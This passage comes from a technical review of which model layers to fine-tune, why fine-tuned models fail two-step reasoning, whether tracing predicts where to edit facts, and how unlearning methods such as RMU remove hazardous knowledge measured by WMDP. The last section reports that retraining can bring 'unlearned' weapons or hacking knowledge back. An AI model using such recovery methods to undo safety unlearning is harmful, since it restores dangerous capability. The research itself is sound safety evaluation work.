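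One layer may be enough because the models could already do the tasks some of the time, which is also why deleting a few weights was enough for Lu and colleagues. The robots, for example, began with success rates of 40–60%. Consistent with this explanation, *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters better at maths but gave limited gains on multiple-choice questions, possibly because those questions require more knowledge.

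### Why the recommendations conflict

The kind of learning explains some of the disagreement. Salim and colleagues taught languages, which requires a model to read and produce new words, so it makes sense that the first and last layers were needed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to strengthen abilities the model already had, so it makes sense that they needed the middle layers. But the maths experiments all taught roughly the same thing, and their results still differ. LS-LoRA probably trains many of the early layers that L2-LoRA holds back, and in earlier experiments on OLMo 2, segments between relative depths of 0.2 and 0.8 worked best.

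The choice of metric also affects which layers appear best to train. Training the top layers of Llama 2 7B improved its answers to simple sums, probably in part by fixing their format. A test that requires a long written solution might favour lower layers instead. Even within one experiment on policies, the late window was best for acquisition and worst for boundedness. The retention test matters too. In the studies by Wu and colleagues and by Zhang, Xie and Zhang, the models scored so close to guessing that small differences in retained knowledge would be hard to detect.

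The number of trained parameters is a less likely explanation, because Ramnauth and Scassellati's main results for facts held when the rank changed, and Wu and colleagues compared two halves of equal size.

The learning rate could explain much of the advantage in retention. If every trained layer changes by the same amount, training a quarter of the layers halves the total change in the weights, as measured by the Frobenius norm. Training all the layers at a lower learning rate might retain just as much knowledge. Wu and colleagues used one learning rate for all three strategies, so they can't rule this out. L2-LoRA and LS-LoRA also restrict the total change, which could be why both reduced forgetting despite treating the early layers differently.

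The total change to the weights can't explain everything, since the layers LS-LoRA chose did better than the same number of randomly chosen layers. LS-LoRA also retained more common sense than two methods that penalise weight changes in every layer. In Llama-3.2-3B, those methods scored 52.5% and 50.9% on common sense, against 58.1% for LS-LoRA, with slightly lower maths scores.

We know least about how model size affects which layers to train. Qwen2.5-14B was the only model in which late layers beat early ones for new words, and it was also the largest in that comparison. But it belongs to a different family from the others, so size may not be the reason. Most of the models in these studies have 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the best layers to train could be different in much larger ones.

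### A coarse sweep with a retention test

The safest default for adding facts about a field is to use LoRA with a low rank in every layer. In Ramnauth and Scassellati's experiments, rank 2 in every layer taught facts far better than rank 32 in any window of layers. Training fewer layers makes more sense when the aim is to teach a procedure, change the style of answers or limit forgetting.

Ramnauth and Scassellati recommend a small sweep over layers before a full training run. A practical version could use a few hundred examples from the domain and compare six options: training each quarter of the layers separately, the first and last eighths together, and all layers. Each option should be tested with at least two learning rates, because a rate that suits eight layers may be too high for 32. The best two or three options need repeat runs, since some scores in the original study differed by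 more than 20 points between experiments.

The test questions should cover direct recall, new wordings, applications of the knowledge, and cases where it doesn't apply. For a hospital, a case where it doesn't apply might involve a drug with a similar name but a different dose. At least some answers should be free text, because a model can get better at choosing the right letter on multiple-choice questions without learning more medicine.

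The retention test should use tasks on which the original model scores well above chance. It can also help to check whether answers marked wrong are correct but in the wrong format. The fairest comparison is between versions of the model that have learned about the same amount. If training all layers at a lower learning rate teaches the model as much as training a few, and the model forgets as little, there is no need to select layers.

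The results below suggest which layers to try training for different goals. None of these studies compared the best layers for two professional fields, such as medicine and law, so they don't show whether the choice should depend on the field.

| What the study taught | Model | Layers that worked best | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented words | Llama-3.1-8B | Early window, among the three windows | 97.2% acquisition | 99.7% with all layers |
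| Invented facts | Llama-3.1-8B | Late window, among the three windows | 52.1% acquisition | 89.6% with all layers |
| Policies | Llama-3.1-8B | Late window for acquisition, middle for boundedness | 93.1% acquisition; 85.8% boundedness | 94.0%; 89.6% with all layers |
| Causes | Llama-3.1-8B | Middle window, among the three windows | 68.0% transfer | 80.2% with all layers |
| Procedures | Llama-3.1-8B | Middle window, among the three windows | 62.4% transfer | 68.7% with all layers |
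| General Chinese text | Qwen3-0.6B | Lower half | 29.4% on C-Eval | 26.6% with all layers |
| Medical text | Qwen3-1.7B | Copies of the layers least important for general ability | 65.4% on CMB | 62.8% with all layers |
| Maths, with a test of common sense | Llama-3.2-3B | Layers that turn the stream most | 66.9% maths; 58.1% common sense | 65.8%; 43.8% with LoRA on all layers |
| Maths | Llama 2 7B | All layers, with a penalty on changes to lower ones | 65.3% on GSM8K | 60.6% with ordinary LoRA |
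| Javanese and Sundanese | Llama 2 7B | First four and last four | Within 2–3% of the baseline | Full fine-tuning |
| Tasks with rewards | Language models in *Is One Layer Enough?* | One middle layer | Can match the baseline | Reinforcement learning on all layers |
| Robot control with rewards | π0.5, an 18-layer language model with an 18-layer movement module | One late layer of the movement module (about 0.78–0.94) | About equal to the baseline | Reinforcement learning on all layers |

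## Why can a fine-tuned model recite a fact but fail to use it?

A fine-tuned model can recall almost every fact in its training data and still fail most questions that combine two of them. One possible reason is that the model retrieves a fact only after the layers that would use it have already run. Another is that the training data stated each fact in only one way.

### A fact in the wrong layer

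To produce a token, a model runs its layers once, in order. This ordering constraint means that layer 14 can use the outputs of layers 1–13, at its own token or at earlier ones, but not the output of layer 20.

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a 32-layer model on data about a new drug, X, including the fact that the enzyme CYP3A4 breaks it down. The model already learned in pretraining that grapefruit juice blocks CYP3A4, and it retrieves that fact in layer 14. A pharmacist asks which fruit juice blocks the enzyme that breaks down drug X. The table shows what happens if fine-tuning stores the new fact in layer 8 or in layer 20.

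| Layer | New fact in layer 8 | New fact in layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Adds "CYP3A4" | Adds nothing relevant |
| 14 | Reads "CYP3A4" and adds "grapefruit" | Finds no enzyme to look up |
| 20 | Adds nothing relevant | Adds "CYP3A4" |
| Output | "Grapefruit" | "CYP3A4" or a guess |

Both versions of the model can name the enzyme, because "CYP3A4" enters the residual stream before the model produces its output. Only the version with the fact in layer 8 can warn about grapefruit juice, which requires a second lookup using the enzyme's name. In Ramnauth and Scassellati's experiments, late layers were the best single region for adding facts, but questions such as which city governs Norvessa needed only one lookup.

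Bad ordering alone can't explain a very low score. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) points out that if facts sat at random depths, the two lookups would be in the right order half the time, so accuracy should be about 50%. With two copies of each fact at random depths, accuracy should be higher, because the order fails only if both copies of the first fact come after both copies of the second, which happens one time in six. One possible cause of a score near zero is fine-tuning that puts all new facts in the same few layers.

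### Sending a late result back down

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) directly tested the ordering constraint using facts from pretraining. They built 82,020 queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which requires getting from the song to John Lennon and then to Yoko Ono. They removed queries that a model could answer with part of the text missing, then studied cases where the model knew both facts separately but still answered the combined query incorrectly.

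To see when the model had identified Lennon, researchers inserted the activation at "Imagine" into another prompt, designed to make the model describe what the activation represented. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate answer first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered the whole query correctly, and at layer 11.9 when it answered incorrectly (relative depths of 0.28 and 0.37). This fits the idea of a late first lookup, but the delay was smaller in three of the other five models and reversed in two.

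Their main test, back-patching, is activation patching within a single prompt. They saved the stream at one token after a later layer, ran the prompt again, and put the saved stream into an earlier layer at the same token. In the drug example, moving the stream from layer 20 to layer 10 would make the enzyme available to layer 14 in time.

Back-patching corrected 32–66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token. But a query counted as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairs, so some successes may be due to chance. Biran and colleagues don't offer it as a practical way to answer questions, because nobody knows in advance which pair to use.

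### Measuring the gap after fine-tuning

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, applied a similar test to newly taught facts. They measured the gap between knowing and using in two ways:

accuracy gap = final accuracy on the taught facts − final accuracy on questions that use them

time lag = epoch when the model reliably answers the new question − epoch when it has memorised the facts

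An epoch is one pass through the training data. The facts came from a biomedical database and an academic one. For example, the model learned that embryos express the gene IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test question was which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in embryos. Before training, the models could answer fewer than 5% of the single-fact biomedical questions.

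The table shows results for three Qwen2.5 models after LoRA training on 1,000 biomedical facts. The last four columns give accuracy on two-step questions.

| Model | Facts recalled | Answering directly | Writing out steps | Unrelated patch | Self-patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 99.8% | 7.8% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 44.0% |
| 3B | 99.7% | 11.4% | 28.8% | 18.4% | 54.2% |
| 7B | 99.6% | 12.4% | 39.0% | 19.4% | 50.4% |

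Three Llama models showed a similar gap. Teaching a model only the facts for one question at a time narrowed the gap. In that setup, Qwen2.5-3B trained with LoRA answered 32% of the two-step questions, and its correct answers came about six epochs after it had memorised the facts. Full fine-tuning raised the share to 61% and shortened the lag to about two epochs.

The models did much better when a question asked what two facts had in common, such as which protein carries two given drugs. They answered 77–87% of these correctly without patching. This fits the ordering constraint, since the model can look up both drugs at the same time.

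### Where moving the activation helps

Self-patching, the method in the last column, copies the stream at the starting entity ("embryo" in the example) from one layer to another. Unlike back-patching, it also copies the stream from earlier layers to later ones. Dai and colleagues repeated self-patching throughout training.

The scans show that a model can contain a fact before it can use it. Among single-question runs of Llama-3.1-8B that eventually succeeded, at least one patch gave the right answer at the moment of memorisation in 73% of runs. Without a patch, the model answered correctly at that point in 12%.

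The most useful patches took the stream from either early or late layers and put it into middle ones. Patching from late layers gives the middle layers information they would otherwise get too late. But the order of the layers doesn't explain why patching from early layers helps, because that information was already available before the middle layers. Perhaps the layers in between change it into a form that the middle layers can't use. Dai and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is misaligned with the computation in the middle layers, rather than emerging too late.

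The gains from self-patching are probably smaller than they appear in the table, because the control had fewer chances to succeed. In the 36-layer Qwen2.5-3B, self-patching could succeed with any of 1,296 pairs of source and target layers. The control inserted an activation from an unrelated question into the same layer it came from, so it had only 36 chances.

A training experiment avoids this problem. Dai and colleagues added a penalty for differences between the stream at a relative depth of about 0.5 and the stream at about 0.75:

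loss = usual loss + λ × ‖h_middle − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²

Here h_late is a fixed target, so training changes the middle layer to match it. In Qwen2.5-3B, this raised accuracy on two-step questions from 9.6% to 18.7% without any patching, and the model still recalled 97.8% of the facts. The improvement in Llama-3.2-3B was smaller, from 13.2% to 15.7%.

In pilot runs on Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was 10.2% with ordinary training, 15.3% when layer 11 was trained to match layer 18, and 15.9% when layer 18 was trained to match layer 11. Making the later layer resemble the earlier one shouldn't have helped if the only problem were that information appeared too late in the model, so it's doubtful that this was the main problem. It may matter more that both layers represent the fact in the same way.

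### Too few forms of each fact

A different explanation lies in the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of these people and tested them on the other half.

When the training data had one biography per person, with the facts always in the same order, the models could recite the biographies but answered only 9.7% of the questions. With five biographies per person, each worded differently and with its sentences shuffled, they answered 96.6%. The models did worse with one biography because they had tied facts such as a person's employer to the preceding sentences. Probes could detect the employer only just before the text named it, whereas with varied biographies they could detect it as soon as the person's name had appeared.

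This could explain part of the gap that Dai and colleagues found. They trained on one question per fact and measured recall with the same questions, so a score of 99.7% doesn't show that the model could recall the fact in different words. The low scores with written steps also suggest limited recall, because a model that could recall both facts flexibly should have answered far more than 39% of the questions once it could write down the intermediate answer.

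But varied wording doesn't seem to be enough. In another part of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model could give everyone's birth month perfectly and still fail to say whether the month was even or odd, unless it wrote the month down first. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) gave each invented person five varied biographies, as well as friends and enemies. Their models answered about 97% of single-fact questions but only 1% of questions such as when someone's friend was born.

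Adding two-step statements to pretraining raised that score to as much as 76% for people who appeared in those statements, but it stayed at 1–2% for everyone else. The models had apparently learned more about particular people rather than a general way to combine facts.

### Telling the explanations apart

A fine-tuned model may fail at two-step questions because it saw too few wordings of each fact, or because the first fact isn't stored in a layer below the second. Balesni and colleagues tried to fix both problems. They taught models facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", with 30 paraphrases of each question and answer. Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models recalled the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse immediately.

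The researchers then trained Llama on the marriages using only layers 0–12 and on the birthplaces using only layers 12–24. The model still did no better than chance. Training in stages also made it worse at recalling single facts, so the test was imperfect, but putting the facts in the right order across the layers was not enough.

A third explanation, which fits these results better, is that a model may learn to produce "Hay" as an answer without learning to use its internal representation of "Hay" to start another lookup. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found evidence for this in an eight-layer model trained on symbols. On single facts, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers only converted it into an output, so training on those facts did not teach the upper layers to look them up. The model failed two-step questions whenever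 the second fact had never been the second step of a training question.

Running the same four layers twice fixed much of this, because the second run could use the lower layers to look up facts about the first run's result. On the kinds of question the models had failed, accuracy across two model designs reached 54–97% with symbols and 62–79% with natural-language facts. This supports a version of the ordering constraint in which the model has the second fact, but only in layers that have already run when it needs that fact.

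The hospital's case may be easier, because only the fact about drug X is new. When Balesni and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B questions that required combining a new fact with one from pretraining, it answered about 20% correctly without writing out any steps. It knew about 65% of the pretraining facts, so it scored a little under a third of what it could have if it had combined the facts perfectly.

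A better test would teach one model each fact in a single wording and another model the same facts in thirty wordings, then apply self-patching to both. The experimenter would choose a pair of layers using some questions, test it on others, and use the same pair for unrelated patches as a control. If wording is the main problem, the thirty-wording model should answer most two-step questions without the patch. If that model recalls reworded facts but still needs the patch, the problem lies in how information moves between layers.

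### Writing out the steps

A model can get around the ordering constraint by writing down its intermediate answer. Once it has written "CYP3A4", that text enters at the first layer as part of the input for the next token. The lookup in layer 14 can then use it, even if the model first retrieved the enzyme in layer 20.

Large models depend less than small ones on written steps to combine facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (January 2026), Ryan Greenblatt tested models on chains of pretraining facts without written steps. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones, while the older GPT-4 managed 9.7% and 3.9%. Gemini's two-step score was 46% without filler, a count from 1 to 300 added after the question. Filler gives the model more tokens to work with but can't carry a result from layer 20 back to layer 1, so the order of the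 layers that hold the facts can't have caused all of the failures without filler.

Writing out steps helps only if the model recognises that it needs the first fact and can recall it in the new context. For example, a pharmacist may not mention enzymes when asking whether a patient on drug X can drink grapefruit juice. Asking for steps can also lower scores. On questions about what two facts had in common, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 77.4% to 39.8%, but Dai and colleagues counted any answer without the required label as wrong, which may explain some of the drop.

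Writing also doesn't help a model search its facts backwards. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could give a person's birth date but almost never name the person from the date and other details, whatever the prompt. The only remedy in their experiments was to include the facts in reverse order in the training data. A model that has only learned to name CYP3A4 when given drug X may likewise be unable to list drug X among the drugs that CYP3A4 breaks down.

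## Does finding where a fact is stored show where to edit it?

Editing a fact often works just as well in layers other than the one tracing points to. Many methods for correcting a fact still trace it to a layer and then change the weights there. This approach, called locate-then-edit, is based on the assumption that the best place to change a fact is where it is stored. For example, a hospital with an outdated dose in its model would trace the dose to, say, layer 8 and rewrite it there.

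### Rewriting one entry in an MLP

Meng and colleagues followed their causal tracing experiments with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the MLP's down matrix, W, as a store of paired vectors. The neuron activations entering W are a key k that identifies the subject, and the output is a value v that holds what the layer adds about that subject, so Wk = v.

To find the key for a subject, ROME puts short random texts before the subject's name and averages the neuron activations at the name's last token. It then searches for a value v* that makes the model give the new answer when v* replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "[subject] is a", so that it doesn't lose track of what the subject is. Finally, ROME changes the matrix:

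W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here k* is the subject's key, and C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from ordinary text. Of all the updates that map k* exactly to v*, this one minimizes the total squared change in the values for the keys in K.

Suppose each key and value has two numbers, and W leaves every key unchanged. The key for "paracetamol" is (1, 1), and we want to change its value from (1, 1) to (1, 6). In ordinary text, the key (1, 0) appears four times and (0, 1) appears once, so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1) and Λ = (0, 5)/1.25 = (0, 4). The new matrix has rows (1, 0) and (1, 5) and gives "paracetamol" the value (1, 6).

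The edit also moves the value for the common key by 1 and the value for the rare key by 4, a total squared change of 4 × 1² + 4² = 20. Without C, both would move by 2.5, for a total of 31.25. ROME therefore shifts the damage towards keys that rarely occur.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of false statements such as "The Space Needle is in Paris". After each edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the original answer for 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. On questions about similar subjects, the correct answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing and 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning of one layer.

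On average across many facts, the edits carried over best to new wordings when made at layer 18 of 48 (a relative depth of 0.38), close to the tracing peak at layer 15. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts. But they also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well, which would leave little reason to look for one best layer.

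### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

An average can hide a mismatch for individual facts. In 2023, Hase and colleagues checked this with 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, already knew. They traced each fact through the MLPs, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time, and then used ROME to edit it at each of nine layers. Their main measure of success was

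rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

where P is the probability of the new answer. If an edit raises it from 20% to 80%, the score is 0.6/0.8 = 75%.

Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4–9, the usual editing range, including some in layers 1–3 and 16–20. Yet edits at layer 6 had an average rewrite score of 99%. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect at layer 6 and edit success there was −0.13, so edits tended to work very slightly worse on facts with a larger tracing effect. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

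The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. However, average scores were above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably came from the difference between the last layer and the rest. That left little for tracing to explain. Paraphrase scores were a fairer test because they varied more for other reasons. The choice of layer explained 27.9% of their variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%, still a small gain.

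Hase and colleagues then tried four other goals: restoring the answer the model gave under noise, erasing a fact, strengthening it, and making the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject's name. They used ROME, its multi-layer successor MEMIT, and two kinds of fine-tuning. Tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation in rewrite scores. It helped most when the edit used the same noisy input as tracing. It added at most 0.3% for erasing facts, the goal for which knowing the storage site might seem most useful.

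The result also held for GPT-2 XL, another set of questions, and a method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them. It even held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

### What newer models show

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, asked whether each fact needs its own editing layer. They edited facts at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B, using a more stable version of ROME. The table shows how often the edits succeeded in three of their tests. One of these, WikiBio, contains longer biographical texts.

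| Model and data | Best layer for each fact | Best single layer for all facts | Layer chosen by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 100% | 98.7% | 94.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, WikiBio | 89.0% | 82.6% | 68.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B, WikiBio | 93.0% | 85.4% | 68.2% |

Editing one fixed layer per model worked nearly as well as editing the best layer for each fact, chosen with hindsight, except on WikiBio. The best fixed layers were similar across datasets but differed between models. Choosing layers by tracing still worked better than choosing them at random, so tracing gives some information about where to edit.

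Datta and colleagues also proposed a quicker way to find a good layer. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in its weights would affect the old answer and the new one, and took the dot product of the two gradients:

score of layer l = sum over facts of ∇_l loss(old answer) · ∇_l loss(new answer)

Editing the layers with the highest scores usually worked better than editing those chosen by tracing, though the average gain in the overall score on GPT-2 XL was only about 2%. Unlike tracing, this method directly tests what the weights in a layer can change.

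Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, examined models that fill in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, tracing effects and edit success had a rank correlation of 0.98 across layers. In another, Dream, the correlation was much weaker. These findings seem to contradict those of Hase and colleagues, but both studies could be right. The correlations compare averages over many facts, so tracing could show roughly which region of a model suits editing without showing which layer suits a particular fact. Park and Jo chose their editing layers by trying them.

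The traced layer can also change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with one prompt, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. Further training can move it too. In *Moir* (2026), the tracing peak in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning. A team that traces a fact in the base model could therefore edit the wrong layers in the chat version.

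Many researchers still use tracing to narrow down which layers to edit. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), for example, used it to choose layers 3–10 of Gemma 2 2B, but also compared eight ranges of layers by editing the same 1,000 facts in each. With a few hundred test facts, this kind of comparison can replace tracing.

### Why an edit can work where the fact isn't stored

The case against inferring storage from editing rests on three premises:

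1. Tracing finds where information about the answer passes through the model in a normal run.
2. An edit only needs a place from which it can override that information.
3. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so many layers can override what others have added.

In the earlier four-layer example, editing layer 3 could change the dose the model gives, even though layer 3 never stored it. The stored dose would remain in place, so the old answer may return when a prompt doesn't produce the edited key. Meng and colleagues found a related limit. Teaching the model that the Space Needle is the landmark in a city doesn't teach it that the landmark in that city is the Space Needle, so each direction needs its own edit.

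A failed edit doesn't show that the fact is absent from the edited layer, because backup layers may still supply it. The fact could also depend on attention weights, which ROME leaves unchanged.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* tested how much a successful intervention proves about location, by changing activations in attention heads instead of weights. Once the changes were optimised, randomly chosen heads worked about as well as those identified by localisation. ROME also optimises its new value for whichever layer it edits, so its success may depend more on the optimisation than on the layer.

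This weakens one argument for the early-storage account. The study of medical facts in LLaMA models found that edits worked best in layers 4–8. That shows those layers are a good place to change such facts, but the facts could be stored elsewhere.

### Can localisation still help?

One possible defence of localisation is that tracing measures the wrong thing. It restores activations, usually in several layers at once, while an edit changes weights. *But is it really in Rome?*, an early critique, notes that the effect is spread over several consecutive MLPs, while ROME edits only one. A method that measured each weight matrix's contribution to a fact might predict editing success better. The gradient scores from Datta and colleagues partly support this, but they identify a good layer for a whole set of facts, so they don't show where any one fact is stored.

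Edit success may also be too easy a test. If editing almost any layer works, success doesn't show whether the edited layer stores the fact or is just a convenient place to override it. Using the new fact to answer related questions is a harder test. On one dataset, editing GPT-2 XL at the layer Datta and colleagues chose, rather than at random layers, raised edit success from 85.4% to 98.5%, but the score for related questions that depend on the edited fact stayed at about 48%. We might expect this if both kinds of edit changed the direct answer without making the new fact available to the layers that would use it in related questions.

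*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing the traced layers with editing the last three layers in a Gemma 3 model that handles images and text. The success rates were almost the same (95.2% and 94.8%). Editing the traced layers did better on a harder, fine-grained test of generalisation (75.0% against 70.9%), but slightly worse at leaving closely related knowledge unchanged (17.4% against 19.8%). The comparison didn't include untraced middle layers, so the gain may have come from avoiding the last layers rather than from tracing.

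So far, tracing hasn't predicted an edit's side effects, though localisation could do this even if it can't predict whether the edit succeeds. In Hase and colleagues' experiments, tracing explained at most 2% more of the variation in how well the model preserved facts about similar subjects. Editing later layers generally did less damage to the model's ability to describe the edited subject, but editing earlier layers gave better results on the other measures, so the best layer depends partly on which kind of damage matters most.

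### What many edits do to the rest of the model

Even a single edit can damage a model. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), single edits with ROME lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 56.7 to 23.4 on questions the edits should not have affected.

Later edits can also undo earlier ones. In the two-number example, the paracetamol edit moved the value for the rare key from (0, 1) to (0, 5). If we use ROME again to move that value back, the value for "paracetamol" changes from (1, 6) to (1, 2), because C contains only keys from ordinary text and so doesn't account for the earlier edit. Real matrices have thousands of dimensions and more room to keep facts apart, but thousands of edits can still interfere with one another.

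One remedy is to calculate the changes for all the facts together. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (November 2026) found that this still worked with 10,000 edits. When the edits arrived one after another, MEMIT and AlphaEdit (which takes earlier edits into account) both failed after 2,000. The models lost general language ability as well as the edited facts.

*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) linked this kind of collapse to changes in a few dominant directions of the weight matrices that general abilities seem to depend on. In tests of up to 20,000 edits, protecting those directions preserved much more of the models' ability. *HiEdit* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to repeated changes to the same set of weights. Its method kept Llama 3 8B close to its original scores on most general tasks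 after 10,000 edits, while most earlier methods declined sharply after 5,000. If that explanation is right, the fixed layer that works best for one edit could be a poor choice for thousands of edits.

Results for a new editing method may not hold for other models or kinds of text. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reported that its method, MOSE, preserved Llama 3 8B's general abilities after many short factual edits. But when *ManiEdit* (2026) applied MOSE to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with longer free-text edits, accuracy on three language tasks fell almost to zero within 500 edits, and with two other methods it fell that low within 100.

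Standard editing tests can miss severe damage. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits in a row with five combinations of model and method. In three of them, accuracy on MMLU exam questions fell to the level of guessing, while edit success stayed at 100% and the usual check on unrelated facts showed no damage.

Editing can also cause damage that MMLU doesn't detect. A cautious LoRA left Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's MMLU score unchanged, but Anand also measured how strongly the model favoured its remembered answer over a different one in a retrieved document. This preference varied widely between facts before editing. After 1,000 edits, the spread had fallen by 36%, even for facts that Anand never edited, and the model had become worse at separating its reliable answers from its unreliable ones. A random weight change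 of the same size had very little effect on this ability. A hospital that corrects a thousand facts this way could have a model that scores as well as before on MMLU but is worse at deciding when to rely on a patient leaflet.

Storing editable facts outside the ordinary layers may avoid some of this damage. *EngramEdit* (2026) changes entries in a separate memory, where the model looks up entries by short sequences of words. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks, though it lost more on recognising paraphrases. The method requires a model with such a memory, but the editor then knows which entries to change without tracing where the fact is stored.

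## Can hazardous knowledge be removed by changing selected layers?

Removing hazardous knowledge requires more than correcting a fact, because the edit must keep the old answer from coming back as well as override it. Training a few layers can lower a model's score on questions about biological weapons or hacking almost to the level of guessing. But researchers who have looked inside such models or trained them a little further have usually found that much of the knowledge was still there.

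### Testing whether a model has forgotten

After unlearning, a model should fail questions about the hazardous topic, keep its other abilities, and stay that way if someone trains it further. The last requirement matters most for models with public weights, because anyone can train them.

Researchers often test for hazardous knowledge with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) first released 4,157 questions in *The WMDP Benchmark*, and the conference version has 3,668. The questions leave out the most dangerous information and cover topics close to it, such as background knowledge that an attacker would need first. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

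Li and colleagues also withheld 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, one of their test models, scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. The public questions therefore seem to be a fair substitute for the withheld ones. MMLU is the usual test of other abilities.

Testing resistance to further training is harder, because a model retrained on the forgotten facts may answer correctly only because it has learned them again. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger avoided this problem by retraining on some of the forgotten facts and testing on others that the model could not work out from the first set. Accuracy on the facts left out of retraining returned to 88% of its original level, according to *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng).

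Other studies report how much of the loss a model recovers:

recovered share = (accuracy after recovery − accuracy after unlearning) / (accuracy before unlearning − accuracy after unlearning)

If a model scores 60% at first, 25% after unlearning and 46% after retraining, it has regained 21 of the 35 percentage points it lost. Its recovered share is therefore 60%, although its accuracy is back to 77% of the original.

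The earlier four-layer example shows why this test can distinguish hidden knowledge from deleted knowledge. Suppose that model can state the doses of 1,000 drugs. Layer 2 supplies each dose as a vector, and layer 4 turns the vector into a number. If unlearning stops layer 4 from producing the numbers, the model fails every question about doses. But retraining on 10 doses could repair layer 4, which would also bring back the other 990. If unlearning instead erases the doses from layer 2, retraining on 10 would restore only those 10.

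### Scrambling the activations at one layer

Along with the benchmark, Li and colleagues introduced an unlearning method called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). It trains the model to produce useless activations at one layer, ℓ, whenever the text is hazardous. They first draw a random direction u of length 1 and keep it fixed. On hazardous text, training pushes the stream towards c·u, where c is a large number. On ordinary text, it keeps the stream close to what the original model produces:

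forget loss = average over hazardous tokens of ‖h_new − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over ordinary tokens of ‖h_new − h_old‖²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

If the stream has two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8), and c is 10, then the target is (6, 8). A hazardous token that starts at (4, 0) has a forget loss of 2² + 8² = 68. Training moves it to (6, 7), which reduces the loss to 1. An ordinary token drifts from (1, 2) to (1.1, 2.2). Its retain loss is 0.05, which adds 5 to the total when α is 100. The hazardous vector is now more than twice its original length and points in a direction that has no meaning for the later layers.

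Li and colleagues found that training only layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ was enough. Their experiments suggested that later layers have difficulty processing activations that have been enlarged in earlier layers. The hazardous text came from biology papers and GitHub, and the ordinary text from Wikipedia. The table shows the original results, on open models that newer models have since outperformed.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
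|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

On Zephyr-7B, three rival methods lowered the MMLU score by 7 to 17 points, and none of them brought the biology score below 43.8%. RMU's average loss on MMLU was small, but its losses were larger on subjects near the target. Scores on virology and computer security fell sharply, while those on college biology and college computer science changed little. The Wikipedia text used in training gave little indication of which parts of virology to keep. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes this kind of problem to the random push, which treats all features of the activations alike, and proposes changing only selected ones.

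### Why low scores were not enough

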